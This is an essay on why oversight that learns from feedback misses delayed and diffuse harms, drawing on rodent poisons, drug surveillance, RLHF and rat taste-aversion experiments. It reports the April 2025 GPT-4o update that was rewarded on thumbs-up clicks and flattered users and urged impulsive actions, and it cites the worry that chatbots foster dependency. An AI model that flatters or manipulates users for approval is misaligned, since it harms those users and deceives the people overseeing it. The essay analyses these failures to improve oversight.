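# Delayed and diffuse harms: why oversight that learns from feedback misses them, and what could catch them in AI

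## How oversight learns from harm, and what it needs in order to learn

Norbormide is a fast-acting rat poison. In *Some laboratory observations on the toxicity and acceptability of norbormide* (Greaves, 1966), caged wild rats that were fed it showed the first signs of poisoning after 15 minutes, and the first death came after 40. Some survivors later avoided the food that had carried the poison. Anticoagulants, which stop the blood from clotting, work slowly. According to *Anticoagulant Rodenticides, Islands, and Animal Welfare Accountancy* (Fisher, Campbell and colleagues, 2019), a poisoned rat usually looks well for three or four days and dies six to nine days after first eating the bait. It keeps eating in the meantime, and can take in well over a lethal amount before it looks ill.

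A rat that survives the poison norbormide learns to avoid it, and much human oversight learns from harm in the same way. Feedback-based oversight changes what is permitted or rewarded in response to observed harms or ratings. This is convenient because nobody has to understand beforehand how a product causes harm, as long as the harm shows up and can be traced to the product. Feedback-based oversight has trouble with harm that comes long after exposure, and with harm spread so thinly that no single case stands out. Both kinds are a concern for artificial intelligence because developers train AI systems partly on people's immediate reactions, and hundreds of millions of people use those systems.

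### One loop in four settings

A wild rat usually eats very little of an unfamiliar food at first, as Armour and Barnett (1950) describe in *The action of dicoumarol on laboratory and wild rats*. If the food contains poison, the rat soon feels the effects and stops eating. If it recovers, it often refuses that bait altogether, which pest controllers call bait shyness. When nothing bad happens, the rat eats more the next time, which psychologists call learned safety. The rat therefore learns from the absence of illness as well as from illness, and people who rely on feedback to oversee something learn in the same way.

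Drug regulators approve a medicine on limited evidence and then watch for harm. According to the World Health Organization's policy paper *Pharmacovigilance*, as few as 500 people and rarely more than 5,000 have taken a new medicine before it goes on sale. Afterwards many more people take it, for longer and alongside other drugs. The European Medicines Agency's *Pharmacovigilance* warns that further side effects may emerge then, and that some rare ones appear only after tens or hundreds of thousands of people have used the product. Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of such effects. Much of its data comes from spontaneous reports, in which a clinician or patient volunteers that a medicine may have caused harm. *From Theory to Practice* (2025) describes the work in phases, in which staff collect and analyse information, assess it, decide and act, communicate the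 decision, and monitor what follows.

An AI developer can use people's ratings as the feedback in this loop. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people rate highly. The developer shows a person two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. This choice is more dependable than a score because people score inconsistently, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. From many such choices, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred answer the higher score. The first model then writes answers, the reward model scores them in place of people, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a further part of the procedure, a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point during this training. The rater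 judges an answer on reading it, perhaps months before anyone could know whether its advice worked, and the basic procedure includes no later check.

An unusually well-documented turn of this loop began in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. Among other changes, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the standard evaluations had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update before launch had liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it sided with the users. It completed the release on a Friday, concluded by Sunday that something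 was wrong, patched the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

That correction was quick, and the fault was conspicuous. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the software developer Simon Willison mentions hearing from several journalists who wanted to write about it. He also quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Milder sycophancy would presumably have passed the same tests and attracted no journalists, while reaching the same audience, which OpenAI put at 500 million people a week.

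Public authorities learn from harm through incident reports. An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did, and incident reporting means collecting accounts of such events to find the cause and prevent a repeat. Older fields have long done this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites aviation, where NASA gathers confidential safety reports for the US aviation regulator. Some AI incident reporting is a legal duty. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules. The EU's AI Act sets a deadline of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents. California gives developers of the most advanced models fifteen days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

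Other incident reporting is voluntary. Two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, accept submissions from anyone and review them before publication. In May 2024 the first had 657 entries and the second had 905, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that they contain only what someone has made public or chosen to submit. Aviation inspired these databases, but *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) notes that AI has no equivalent of aviation's specialist crash investigators.

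Most of this machinery suits events that happen on a specific date. The AIAAIC definition requires an incident to be "sudden". The OECD's definition, which many others borrow, also allows for a series of events, but Sidhu and colleagues' list of unsolved problems still includes how to count harm that one model spreads across many people.

### Five steps, and a break at each

In all four settings, learning from harm takes the same five steps:

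1. Harm occurs.
2. Someone notices it.
3. Someone attributes it to its cause.
4. Someone acts on that finding.
5. The action still helps.

Learning from harm can fail because the overseer has to decide before the harm has happened. Suppose a medicine injures one patient in 10,000. A trial of 5,000 people then has about a 60% chance of including no injured patients. If the injury takes ten years to develop, a six-month trial of any size will miss it, and the regulator will approve the medicine based on an accurate record of no harm during the trial.

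Harm that has occurred can go unnoticed, even by the person who suffers it. The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* contrasts two kinds of hiring software. One rejects candidates outright, and they know it. The other consistently ranks certain candidates a little lower, and over hundreds of vacancies the damage may be as serious. Each of these candidates sees only another unsuccessful application, so they do not know there is any harm to report. This is a problem for oversight because, as Sidhu and colleagues observe, providers may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects from their own data and then depend entirely on reports from the people affected.

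Attribution fails when an outcome has too many possible causes. In *Diet sampling by wild Norway rats offered several unfamiliar foods*, Beck, Hitchcock and Galef (1988) offered laboratory-bred wild rats three new foods at once and timed their visits to each cup. The rats were hesitant to start, but about 70% moved on to a second new food within half an hour of eating from the first. Earlier writers had supposed that rats try one new food and wait to see its effect. The researchers used no poison, but if one of the foods had caused illness an hour later, a rat would have had little basis for telling which one to avoid. A longer delay makes attribution harder because more possible causes accumulate in the interval. The longest delay at which a learner still connects an outcome to its cause is its attribution window.

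Sometimes people know the cause of a harm and do nothing. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* reports that around 1961, toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont realised that low doses of PFAS, a family of synthetic chemicals, seemed to enlarge the livers of rats. They later found signs of links to birth defects and prostate cancer. The company suppressed the evidence, and PFAS went into raincoats, food packaging and eventually drinking water. OpenAI also failed to act on a warning when it overruled its uneasy testers, but that lapse was far milder and more forgivable, because the testers had only a feeling that something was wrong and the numbers were favourable.

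Action can also come too late. A rat that has eaten anticoagulant bait for several days eventually loses its appetite, which Fisher and colleagues describe as typically the first visible sign of poisoning. By then the rat may already have eaten a lethal amount and passed the point of no return, after which stopping exposure no longer prevents the harm.

The early breaks, unlike the later ones, make a harmful product look safe. When harm has yet to occur, or nobody has noticed or traced it, the overseer receives no complaints, just as with a safe product. Like the rat that returns for a larger meal, an overseer who treats this silence as reassurance will then permit more of the product.

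### Four ways for harm to be hard to see

Delayed harm has a long latency, the time between exposure to a cause and the first noticeable harm from it. A long latency makes the harm harder to trace to its cause and allows more people to be exposed before it appears. If a product's users double every year and its injuries take three years to develop, it will have eight times as many users when the first injuries appear as it had when the first people injured started using it.

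Diffuse harm is spread over so many people or occasions that no single case reveals its cause. It can be immediate, as when the ranking software harms a candidate on the day of the application, but it stays hidden because the harm in each instance is small. In *Alignment Plausibility*, Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026) argue that a chatbot may harm a single person this way, by fostering dependency or reinforcing distorted beliefs over weeks and months of conversation, although no single conversation contains anything that a safety filter would flag. They add that safety measures have mostly addressed acute crises such as suicide risk, which are visible and create legal risk for developers.

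Harm can also be missed when its background rate is high, meaning that the same bad outcome often occurs without the suspected cause. A handful of cases of an almost unknown disease will make doctors suspicious, but extra cases of a familiar one may not. Suppose that one patient in a hundred has a heart attack each year anyway, and that a new medicine raises this by a tenth. A doctor with 50 patients on the medicine would expect eleven heart attacks in twenty years instead of ten. Even an attentive doctor would not notice that difference. To detect it, someone has to pool the records of thousands of patients and compare them with those of people who did not take the drug.

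Finally, harm can become irreversible before it is visible. This is easy to confuse with delay, but a harm noticed late may still be reversible. A person who lets a calculator do all their arithmetic may take years to notice that they have lost the skill. Finding out late leaves them worse off, but they can probably still recover much of the skill with practice.

Real cases mix these features. Anticoagulant poisoning is delayed, and irreversible before it is visible, but it isn't diffuse, because anyone who opened up the dead rat would find the bleeding at once. Dependency on a chatbot, if it is as common as Williams and colleagues fear, would be delayed and diffuse and would also resemble ordinary loneliness. How far people recover from it is unknown. The mixture matters because the features have different remedies. For instance, a larger sample helps to find diffuse harm but doesn't shorten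 the delay before harm appears.

### Why pests and medicines are informative

Several kinds of evidence help show when such a loop fails. Theorists can work out how delay and dilution affect an idealised learner. Psychologists have varied the time between rats tasting something and falling ill, and pest controllers have tested slow-acting baits in the laboratory and the field. Medicine has case histories of late side effects and surveillance methods developed to detect them. The evidence on AI itself comes from training experiments, and from trials and observational studies of people who use it for months. Claims about its harm to whole societies rest mostly on argument.

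Rodent control is informative because people have deliberately tried to defeat an animal that learns. They know what the poison was, when the rat ate it and how much, with a precision that studies of social harm lack. The commercial record also suggests that rats have more trouble learning to avoid slow poisons. *The Enigma of Norbormide, a Rattus-Selective Toxicant* (2024) reports that norbormide's use dwindled in the 1970s, partly because rats developed an aversion to its taste and partly because it did poorly in the field, while slow anticoagulants spread around the world. This isn't a clean test of delay, since the poisons differ in taste and in much else, and Armour and Barnett found signs of shyness even towards a slow one. A rat also learns only from its own illness, whereas people can compare many cases and order post-mortems.

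Unlike the rat, drug regulators have records, statisticians and the legal power to withdraw a product. If they miss a harm for years, inattention is a less convincing explanation than it would be elsewhere. However, the record is skewed towards harms that someone eventually caught, and we can't tell from it how many were never caught.

*Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) also describes a weakness in the comparison with AI. A drug typically has a stable, well-defined chemical composition, whereas an AI system changes with its updates and with the setting where people use it. Researchers can still measure its effects without understanding the mechanism, as they do with drugs, but the system may change before they finish. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year in ChatGPT. At that pace, a harm that took two years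 to appear would come to light about ten versions after the one that caused it.

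## Theory: what delay and dilution do to a learner

### Exposure grows while the harm is hidden

An overseer who waits for harm lets more people use the product in the meantime. Suppose the number of users doubles every *d* months and the latency is *L* months. Between the day the first users start and the day they first show harm, the number doubles *L/d* times, so exposure grows by a factor of

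2^(L/d)

If a harm takes 24 months to appear and the number of users doubles every six months, the product has 16 times as many users by the time the first ones fall ill. At that point, 15 of every 16 users have not had the product long enough to show any harm. If 1,000 people started on the first day and the product injures 1% of its users, the overseer sees about ten injuries, and up to 150 more may follow.

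A slow response increases exposure just as latency does, so six months of deliberation after the first injuries would double the exposure again. Slower growth greatly reduces exposure, because only the ratio of latency to doubling time matters. If users doubled every 24 months instead of every six, exposure would only have doubled by the time harm appeared. The formula stops applying when a product runs out of new users, but by then almost everyone has been using it, so few unexposed people remain for comparison.

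### Small effects need large numbers

Some harms are so distinctive that a single case would reveal the cause. Even then, the overseer has to watch enough people to see one. If the harm strikes each person independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no case among *n* people is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *n* gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a harm that affects 1 person in 1,000, the overseer must observe about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Safety and Effectiveness of Motherwort Injection for Hemostasis and Menstrual Regulation*, the protocol for a study of a medicine already on sale, uses the rule to calculate that a side-effect rate of 0.079% requires about 3,800 people. The researchers plan to enrol 20,000 because one case would be little help in estimating how common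 the side effects are or identifying who is at risk.

The rule also works in reverse. If a trial of *n* people finds no cases, the true risk could still be as high as 3/n, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies use this limit to state the frequency of side effects that appeared only after a medicine went on sale, and that it can make them look more common than they are. The caution is understandable, because a trial of 3,000 people could find no cases of a harm that would injure 1,000 of the first million users.

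A background rate makes the task much harder. Take again the imaginary medicine that raises the yearly risk of a heart attack from 1.0% to 1.1%. The excess is still 1 in 1,000, but the overseer now has to compare people who take the medicine with people who don't. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of mistaking a chance difference for a real effect (5% significance) and a 20% chance of missing a real one (80% power). *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* gives the formula for the number of people needed in each group:

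n = [z₁ √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂ √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two risks, 0.010 and 0.011, and p̄ is their average, 0.0105. The values of *z* express the two accepted chances of error, and *Statistical primer* lists them as 1.960 and 0.842. Both square roots come to about 0.14415, so

n = [1.960 × 0.14415 + 0.842 × 0.14415]² / 0.001² ≈ 0.1631 / 0.000001 ≈ 163,000

The overseer needs 163,000 people in each group, 54 times as many as the rule of three requires. Halving the risk of an unmistakable harm doubles the number of people needed, but halving the excess over a background rate roughly quadruples it, because the formula squares the difference. The overseer would then need about 637,000 people per group. Larger effects need far fewer people. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* gives the example of a rise in repeat operations from 5% to 10%, which needs only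 433 patients per group.

The effects of delay and dilution multiply. If the extra harm took 24 months to appear, the overseer would need 163,000 people who had used the product for that long. With users doubling every six months, 2.6 million people would be using the product by the time it had them, and about 2,600 of those users would eventually suffer the extra harm.

### When a warning comes in time

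Feedback protects the person who receives it only if

W + R < N

where *W* is the time from first exposure to the first warning, *R* is the time it takes to recognise the warning and stop, and *N* is the time from first exposure to the point of no return. A rat that only nibbles norbormide may meet this condition. With an anticoagulant, *W* alone can exceed *N*, and then no quickness of response will help.

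People can also learn from other people's illnesses. For a person who starts *s* months after the first user, the condition is W + R < s + N, which is easier to meet. Suppose that the warning takes 24 months, the response takes six, the point of no return comes after 12 months' use, and the number of users doubles every six months. When the overseer acts, in month 30, there are 32 times as many users as at the start. Those who started before month 18 have passed the point of no return. They number eight times the original group, or a quarter of all users, and the other three quarters can still benefit. Feedback that comes too late for every early user can therefore protect most of the later ones, provided that someone pools the cases and has the power to stop the exposure.

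That power may itself weaken as use spreads. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the dilemma of control. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies* quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive and slow. According to the passage reproduced in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), this is because the technology has by then become part of the economic and social fabric. Other technologies come to depend on it, so altering one means altering many. In the inequality, *R* grows while the overseer waits for *W*.

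The dilemma is worse for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that risk management has tended to work better when people understood how the harm happened, even if the technology was new, and when they could build precautions into equipment and bureaucratic routine. It has worked less well when the mechanism was newly discovered, when the risk depended on how people responded to the innovation, and when the technology was a diffuse, loosely defined capability.

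AI looks closer to the difficult cases. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that much of AI's harm will be delayed and will shift as companies adapt to regulation, so a regulator may see compliance improve while the harm appears elsewhere. The paper has no data on how often this happens, but the mechanism is a reason to doubt that *W* and *R* will stay fixed while an overseer measures them.

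### What a filter for visible harm leaves behind

If an overseer removes products with prompt, visible harm, most of the harm that remains will be delayed or hard to see, even if nobody intends this. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate products, and a short safety test removes 95% of those with prompt harm but only 5% of those with delayed harm. The developer then keeps only products that users like immediately. Suppose 80% of the products with delayed harm pass this popularity test, compared with 40% of the rest, because whatever causes the harm later also makes them pleasant now.

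| | Candidates | After the safety test | After the popularity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 700 | 700 | 280 |
| Prompt harm | 200 | 10 | 4 |
| Delayed harm | 100 | 95 | 76 |
| Delayed harm as a share of all products | 10% | 12% | 21% |
| Delayed harm as a share of harmful products | 33% | 90% | 95% |

The safety test is well worth having because it cuts the proportion of harmful products from 30% to 13%. But nine in ten of the remaining harmful products now cause delayed harm, and an overseer whose experience comes from harms that appear quickly may be looking for the wrong signs. If the developer replaces the rejected products with new candidates from the same source and tests them in the same way, the 1,000 products that pass will include 118 with delayed harm, more than in the original batch.

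The popularity test favours delayed harm more, but only because of the assumption that immediate appeal and later damage go together. If they were unrelated, the test would leave the shares unchanged. How often they go together is an empirical question that matters for AI models that developers train on immediate ratings. Entomologists looking for fire ant baits deliberately used this kind of filter, keeping poisons that the ants would eat readily and that killed them slowly.

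People who learn by trial and error can drift the same way. In *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, 249 people ran a simulated service company four times, setting pay and the structure of work over 24 simulated quarters each time. Investing in a capable workforce was 50% more profitable in the end than keeping labour cheap, but it cost money first. The experimenters randomly assigned participants to short or long delays between decisions and results. Those with long delays favoured cheap labour more and ended up with less profitable strategies. The effect was statistically clear but modest, and the regressions that included it accounted for at most 7% of the variation between participants. *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* reports the same preference for rapid returns among experienced managers, who were also more confident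 in their prior beliefs and did worse than other participants when those beliefs were wrong.

### Which action caused the result?

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives rewards or penalties, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. If a penalty arrives after many actions, the program has to work out which of them caused it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

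A common approach credits each action with all the rewards and penalties that follow it, but counts later ones for less. If the weight falls by 1% per step, a penalty that comes 100 steps after an action counts for 37% of its value, and one 1,000 steps later counts for 0.004%. Almost any harm, if it comes late enough, will then have little effect on which actions the program learns to take.

Giving later penalties full weight creates a different problem, because the learner needs more trials to link a penalty to a distant cause. Suppose each of the *k* actions between a cause and its effect adds the same amount of independent random variation to the result. The total variance is then *k* times the variance from one action, and the number of trials needed to detect a given effect rises in proportion. A program that has to detect effects across 1,000 actions therefore needs roughly 100 times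 as many trials as one that has to detect them across ten. Delay thus dilutes the evidence of a cause by mixing its effect with variation from every action that follows.

Formal models of organisational learning typically assume that payoffs immediately follow the actions that produced them, according to *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning* (Rahmandad, 2008).

### What the theorems promise

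Mathematicians have studied delay most precisely in online learning, where a learner makes a series of decisions and adjusts as feedback comes in. They measure performance by regret, which is how much more total reward the learner would have collected by following the best single strategy throughout. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows how much regret a delay adds, which depends on how the outcomes arise.

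In the harsher setting, outcomes can follow any pattern, including the worst one for the learner. If feedback always arrives τ rounds late, the learner can run τ + 1 copies of an ordinary algorithm and let them take turns. By the time a copy's turn comes round again, the feedback on its last decision has arrived, so no copy experiences any delay. The price is that each copy learns from only a fraction of the rounds. If an ordinary algorithm's regret over *n* rounds is at most f(n), the regret of the whole arrangement is at most

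(τ + 1) × f(n / (τ + 1))

For many algorithms, f(n) grows with the square root of *n*, so a delay of τ rounds multiplies the bound by √(τ + 1). A delay of 99 rounds makes the bound ten times as large.

Delay does much less harm if each option's outcomes keep coming from the same probability distribution, because an old result is then as informative as a new one. The learner can store results as they arrive. When it has none left for the option it needs to examine, it keeps choosing that option until another result arrives. Delay then adds a fixed amount to the bound instead of multiplying it. Suppose one of two treatments gives each patient 0.1 units less benefit, and results arrive 1,000 patients late. The delay adds at most 100 units of lost benefit, whether 10,000 patients follow or ten million.

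With ordinary algorithms of this kind, average regret per decision still shrinks towards zero in both settings as decisions accumulate. Joulani and colleagues believed that delay really does multiply regret in one setting and add to it in the other, but they had matching lower bounds only for learners who see how every option would have turned out. Later researchers have relaxed several of the conditions. *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2025) cites studies of unknown delays, delays chosen by an adversary, robustness to excessive delays and learners with limited capacity.

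These results are encouraging for anyone who relies on feedback, but slow harm violates several of the 2013 paper's assumptions. The most basic is that feedback eventually arrives. The model allows very long random delays, but their average must be finite, and an injury that nobody notices or reports produces no feedback at all.

Each piece of feedback comes with a timestamp showing which decision it belongs to, so the learner never has to solve the credit assignment problem. When a patient develops cancer, no such label shows which decision led to it.

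The smaller, additive penalty for delay holds only if delays are also independent of outcomes. Slow harms break this condition because the benefits arrive first. Suppose a product gives every user one unit of benefit on the first day and harms one user in twenty by 100 units ten years later. Its average value is 1 − 5 = −4 per user, but for ten years every recorded outcome is +1, so a learner that averages the outcomes received so far will keep choosing it.

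Growth also makes delay more harmful. The extra regret from delay depends on the largest number of decisions still awaiting feedback. With one decision per round and a fixed delay, that number stays constant, so it matters less as decisions accumulate. But if the number of users doubles every six months and feedback takes 24 months, feedback is outstanding for 15/16 of all users, and the extra regret grows as fast as the user base for as long as that growth continues.

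Regret is also a running total, so enough good later decisions can make the average loss as small as one likes. That makes it a reasonable way to judge a program choosing advertisements, one of the paper's motivating examples, but it is of little use for judging a single irreversible loss.

### People managing systems with delays

Human decision-makers can do badly even when the feedback is complete and they know about the delay. Sterman (1989), in *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, asked 49 people, including MIT students, economists and several company presidents, to manage the part of a simulated economy that makes capital equipment. In each of 36 two-year periods they decided how much new capacity to order, knowing that it would arrive later. Demand from the rest of the economy rose once, from 450 units to 500, and stayed there. The screen showed every variable and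 the full history, and there was no time limit.

The score was the average gap between capacity and what the economy needed, so lower was better. The best possible score was 19 and the mean was 591, 31 times as high. Without one disastrous run, the mean was still 432. Players ordered more when capacity fell short, saw no immediate improvement and ordered more again, until all the capacity they had ordered arrived and left them with a huge surplus. Only four of the 49 regained a steady state before the end. When Sterman fitted a decision rule to each player's orders, he found no significant evidence in 27 cases that the player had allowed for capacity already on order.

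A second experiment suggests that people blame outside causes when this happens. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, analysed a game in which four players run a beer supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Orders and deliveries take weeks to pass between them. Customers buy four cases a week, then eight from the fifth week. In the 11 games with reliable records, factory orders peaked at 32 cases on average, and teams' costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. The average player gave beer already on order about a third of the weight it deserved. When asked afterwards to sketch customer demand, most players drew a large rise and fall, and most blamed the customers for swings that the players' own earlier orders had caused.

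An overseer who learns of the first injuries from a fast-growing product is in a similar position, because most of the harm may already be on its way. But these players were balancing stocks, not looking for hidden injuries, and their orders fed back into demand, which made the task difficult for reasons unrelated to delay. Diehl (1989), in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, varied the strength and delay of such feedback separately and could show an effect only for strength.

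The failure is not necessarily permanent. Fu and Gonzalez found that people improved significantly at the beer game with repeated practice. But in *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, people managed a new product over repeated trials, and experience did not reduce the damage done by complex feedback. Sterman gives the example of inexperienced drinkers, who drink too much because alcohol takes time to act but usually learn, since they feel the effects by the next morning. He adds that in many economic settings, learning may take longer than a decision-maker stays in the job. If a harm took twenty years to appear, an official would be unlikely to get even two rounds of practice in a career.

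### How far memory and statistics help

One objection is that a learner with written records and statistics can have a long attribution window. A health service, for instance, can look up what a patient took twenty years ago.

This solves a large part of the problem. Records supply the timestamps that the theorems assume. Statisticians can treat "no harm yet" as an unfinished (censored) observation instead of a clean result. They can also test many possible causes without a proportional increase in sample size. Testing 1,000 possible causes at 5% significance would produce about 50 false alarms if none of them had any effect. Dividing the 5% by 1,000 makes even one false alarm unlikely, and it raises the number of people needed in the heart attack example from 163,000 per group to about 498,000, which is only about three times as many.

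Someone has to have started keeping the records before anyone knew what to look for, though, and the groups have to be comparable. If people who take a medicine were already less healthy, a larger sample will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong difference. And if nearly everyone uses a product, there may be no unexposed group left unless someone withheld it from some people, called a holdout group, at the start.

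Even perfect records do not make a harm appear sooner, and anyone who passes the point of no return before it appears gets no warning. A leading indicator, an early measurement that predicts the harm, could shorten the wait. But it first has to be shown to predict the harm, and the direct way to do that is to wait for the harm at least once.

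## Laboratory experiments on rats: how late an illness can come and still be blamed on food

A rat has no record of what it ate, so its attribution window depends on its memory. Psychologists have measured this window by giving rats a new flavour, making them ill after a delay, and later checking how much of the flavour they drink. If they drink less than rats that stayed healthy, they have a conditioned taste aversion, a learned avoidance of a taste that preceded illness.

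### A rule about timing

In the early 1950s, John Garcia was studying the effects of radiation on rats at a US Navy laboratory. He noticed that if rats drank from plastic bottles before radiation made them sick, they later refused water from plastic bottles but still drank from glass ones. American Scientist's *Taste, Sickness, and Learning* (2015) describes how he guessed that the plastic gave the water a taste, and tested this by giving rats water sweetened with saccharin during irradiation. After one such session, the rats avoided saccharin for more than a month.

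In 1966, most psychologists believed that an animal connects two events only if they happen close together. In experiments that paired lights or sounds with food or electric shocks, a gap of more than a few seconds usually prevented learning. That year, Garcia, Ervin and Koelling gave rats sweet water, then injected them with a nausea-causing drug after varying delays. Garcia (1981), in *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe*, recalls that delays of up to 30 minutes had little effect on how strongly the rats came to avoid the sweet water. Rats still learned to avoid it when the injection came 75 minutes after the drink.

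After two journals rejected the paper, the team tried a beneficial injection. Rats deficient in thiamine, a vitamin, drank water sweetened with saccharin and then received a thiamine injection. They later drank more saccharin, and a delay of 30 minutes before the injection again made little difference.

Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, notes that nobody has found learning with delays of four to six hours outside taste aversion. In other situations, according to Kwok and Boakes (2015) in *Taste aversion learning despite long delays*, a gap of more than a minute typically prevents learning. A rat can therefore link harm to food after a far longer delay than it can for most other causes.

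### How late the illness can come

Smith and Roll (1967), in *Trace conditioning with X-rays as an aversive stimulus*, tried much longer delays. They trained thirsty rats to drink water for 20 minutes a day, and one day replaced the water with a 0.1% saccharin solution that the rats had never tasted. Different groups received X-rays 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 6 or 12 hours later, while control rats went through the same routine with a sham exposure. A day after the exposure, each rat was given a bottle of water and a bottle of saccharin solution for 48 hours. The researchers swapped the bottles' positions halfway through, in case a rat preferred one side.

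The irradiated rats avoided saccharin to some degree even after a 12-hour delay, but their difference from the controls was only marginally significant (Spector, 2019, *A Tribute to James C. Smith in Celebration of His 90th Birthday*). With a 4% sucrose solution, they showed avoidance only at delays of up to about 6 hours. Why the limit was longer for saccharin is still unclear, but Spector speculates that saccharin has a bitter component that makes it easier to notice.

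Other researchers found limits in the same range. Revusky (1968) paired sucrose with X-rays, and Kalat and Rozin (1973), in *"Learned Safety" as a Mechanism in Long-Delay Taste-Aversion Learning in Rats*, cite his work as evidence that rats can learn across a delay of several hours. Green and Rachlin (1976), in *Learned taste aversions in rats as a function of delay*, spun rats on a turntable instead of using poison or radiation. The rats avoided saccharin they had drunk up to 9 hours before the spinning. The strength of the aversion depended on the number of rotations, whether the ride was short and fast or long and slow.

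| Experiment | What the rats drank | What made them ill | Longest delay reported with an aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia, Ervin and Koelling | Saccharin | Nausea-producing drug | 75 minutes |
| Kalat and Rozin | Protein solution | Lithium chloride | 4 hours (next delay tested: 24) |
| Revusky | Sucrose | X-rays | Several hours |
| Smith and Roll | Sucrose | X-rays | About 6 hours |
| Green and Rachlin | Saccharin | Rotation | 9 hours |
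| Smith and Roll | Saccharin | X-rays | 12 hours, marginally |

These limits are approximate. Smith and Roll tested no delays between 6 and 12 hours, and a delay counts as too long once the difference between groups is too small to detect, which depends on the number of rats and on the test. In two of Kalat and Rozin's experiments, some rats were poisoned half an hour after drinking a solution and others after four hours, and both groups drank less than a millilitre of it when they could choose water instead. The groups differed only when the solution was all they had to drink. In earlier work, Kalat and Rozin found no significant aversion to a 10% sucrose solution after a 6-hour delay, though Smith and Roll's rats still avoided a weaker one at that delay.

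An anticoagulant takes much longer than any of these delays to make a rat visibly ill. A rat that eats one usually looks well for three or four days, six to eight times the 12-hour delay at which Smith and Roll could barely detect learning, and pest controllers exploit that difference.

### Which cause gets the blame

An illness usually has several possible causes, and rats link it to some more readily than others. Garcia and Koelling (1966) gave rats saccharin-flavoured water from a spout that triggered a light and a noise with each lick. They then made some rats ill with radiation or lithium and gave others electric shocks to the feet. The ill rats later avoided the sweet taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the reverse. In *Cues*, Garcia, McGowan and colleagues (1968) found the same pattern with food pellets. Rats made ill learned to avoid a flavour but not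 a pellet size, while shocked rats learned to avoid a size but not a flavour.

Neither experiment had a control group, so illness may just have made rats wary of tastes in general. Domjan and his student Van Miller found that illness and shock do have such general effects, but could no longer detect them six hours later. They then gave each conditioned rat both an illness and a shock, a day apart, but only one of the two came right after the taste or the light. When they tested the rats several days later, they found the original pattern, even though each rat had had only one pairing.

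This bias narrows the possible causes, but it can also make a rat miss a useful clue, such as a smell. Garcia reports that rats could learn to avoid an odour by itself if illness followed at once, but not if it came 30 minutes later. When the odour came with a taste, rats learned to avoid the odour even if illness came two hours later. Hawks showed something similar with colour. If a black mouse made them ill, they then refused both black and white mice. If the black mouse also tasted different, they rejected black mice on sight and kept eating white ones.

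Rats also blame new tastes more readily than familiar ones. Kalat and Rozin cite several experiments in which rats tasted both before falling ill and became more averse to the new taste, even if the familiar one had come later. Wittlin and Brookshire (1968), in *Apomorphine-induced conditioned aversion to a novel food*, obtained the effect with only the more palatable of two new substances. Garcia lists learned aversions to familiar foods in rats, coyotes, hawks and children, so novelty is not essential.

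A tendency to blame new foods for illness can lead to blaming the wrong one. Children having chemotherapy often lose their liking for foods they ate around the time of treatment. American Scientist describes how Ilene Bernstein and her colleagues gave some of them an unusual ice cream just before a session. The children later ate less of the ice cream, which had not caused their nausea, and kept more of their appetite for normal food. The mistake helped these children, but a rat that blames a harmless new food may go on eating the familiar one that made it ill.

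### Why a longer delay weakens the aversion

One possible explanation is that an aftertaste lingers until the illness begins, so the delay is shorter than it looks. Kwok and Boakes regard an experiment by Nachman (1970) as the best evidence against this. Nachman's rats learned to avoid a drink by its temperature, even though the liquid must have reached body temperature soon after they swallowed it.

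Another explanation is that the memory of the taste fades slowly. Kwok and Boakes doubt this too, because rats learn to connect one taste with another only when the two are a few seconds apart. If the memory of a taste stayed strong for hours, rats should also be able to connect tastes that are further apart.

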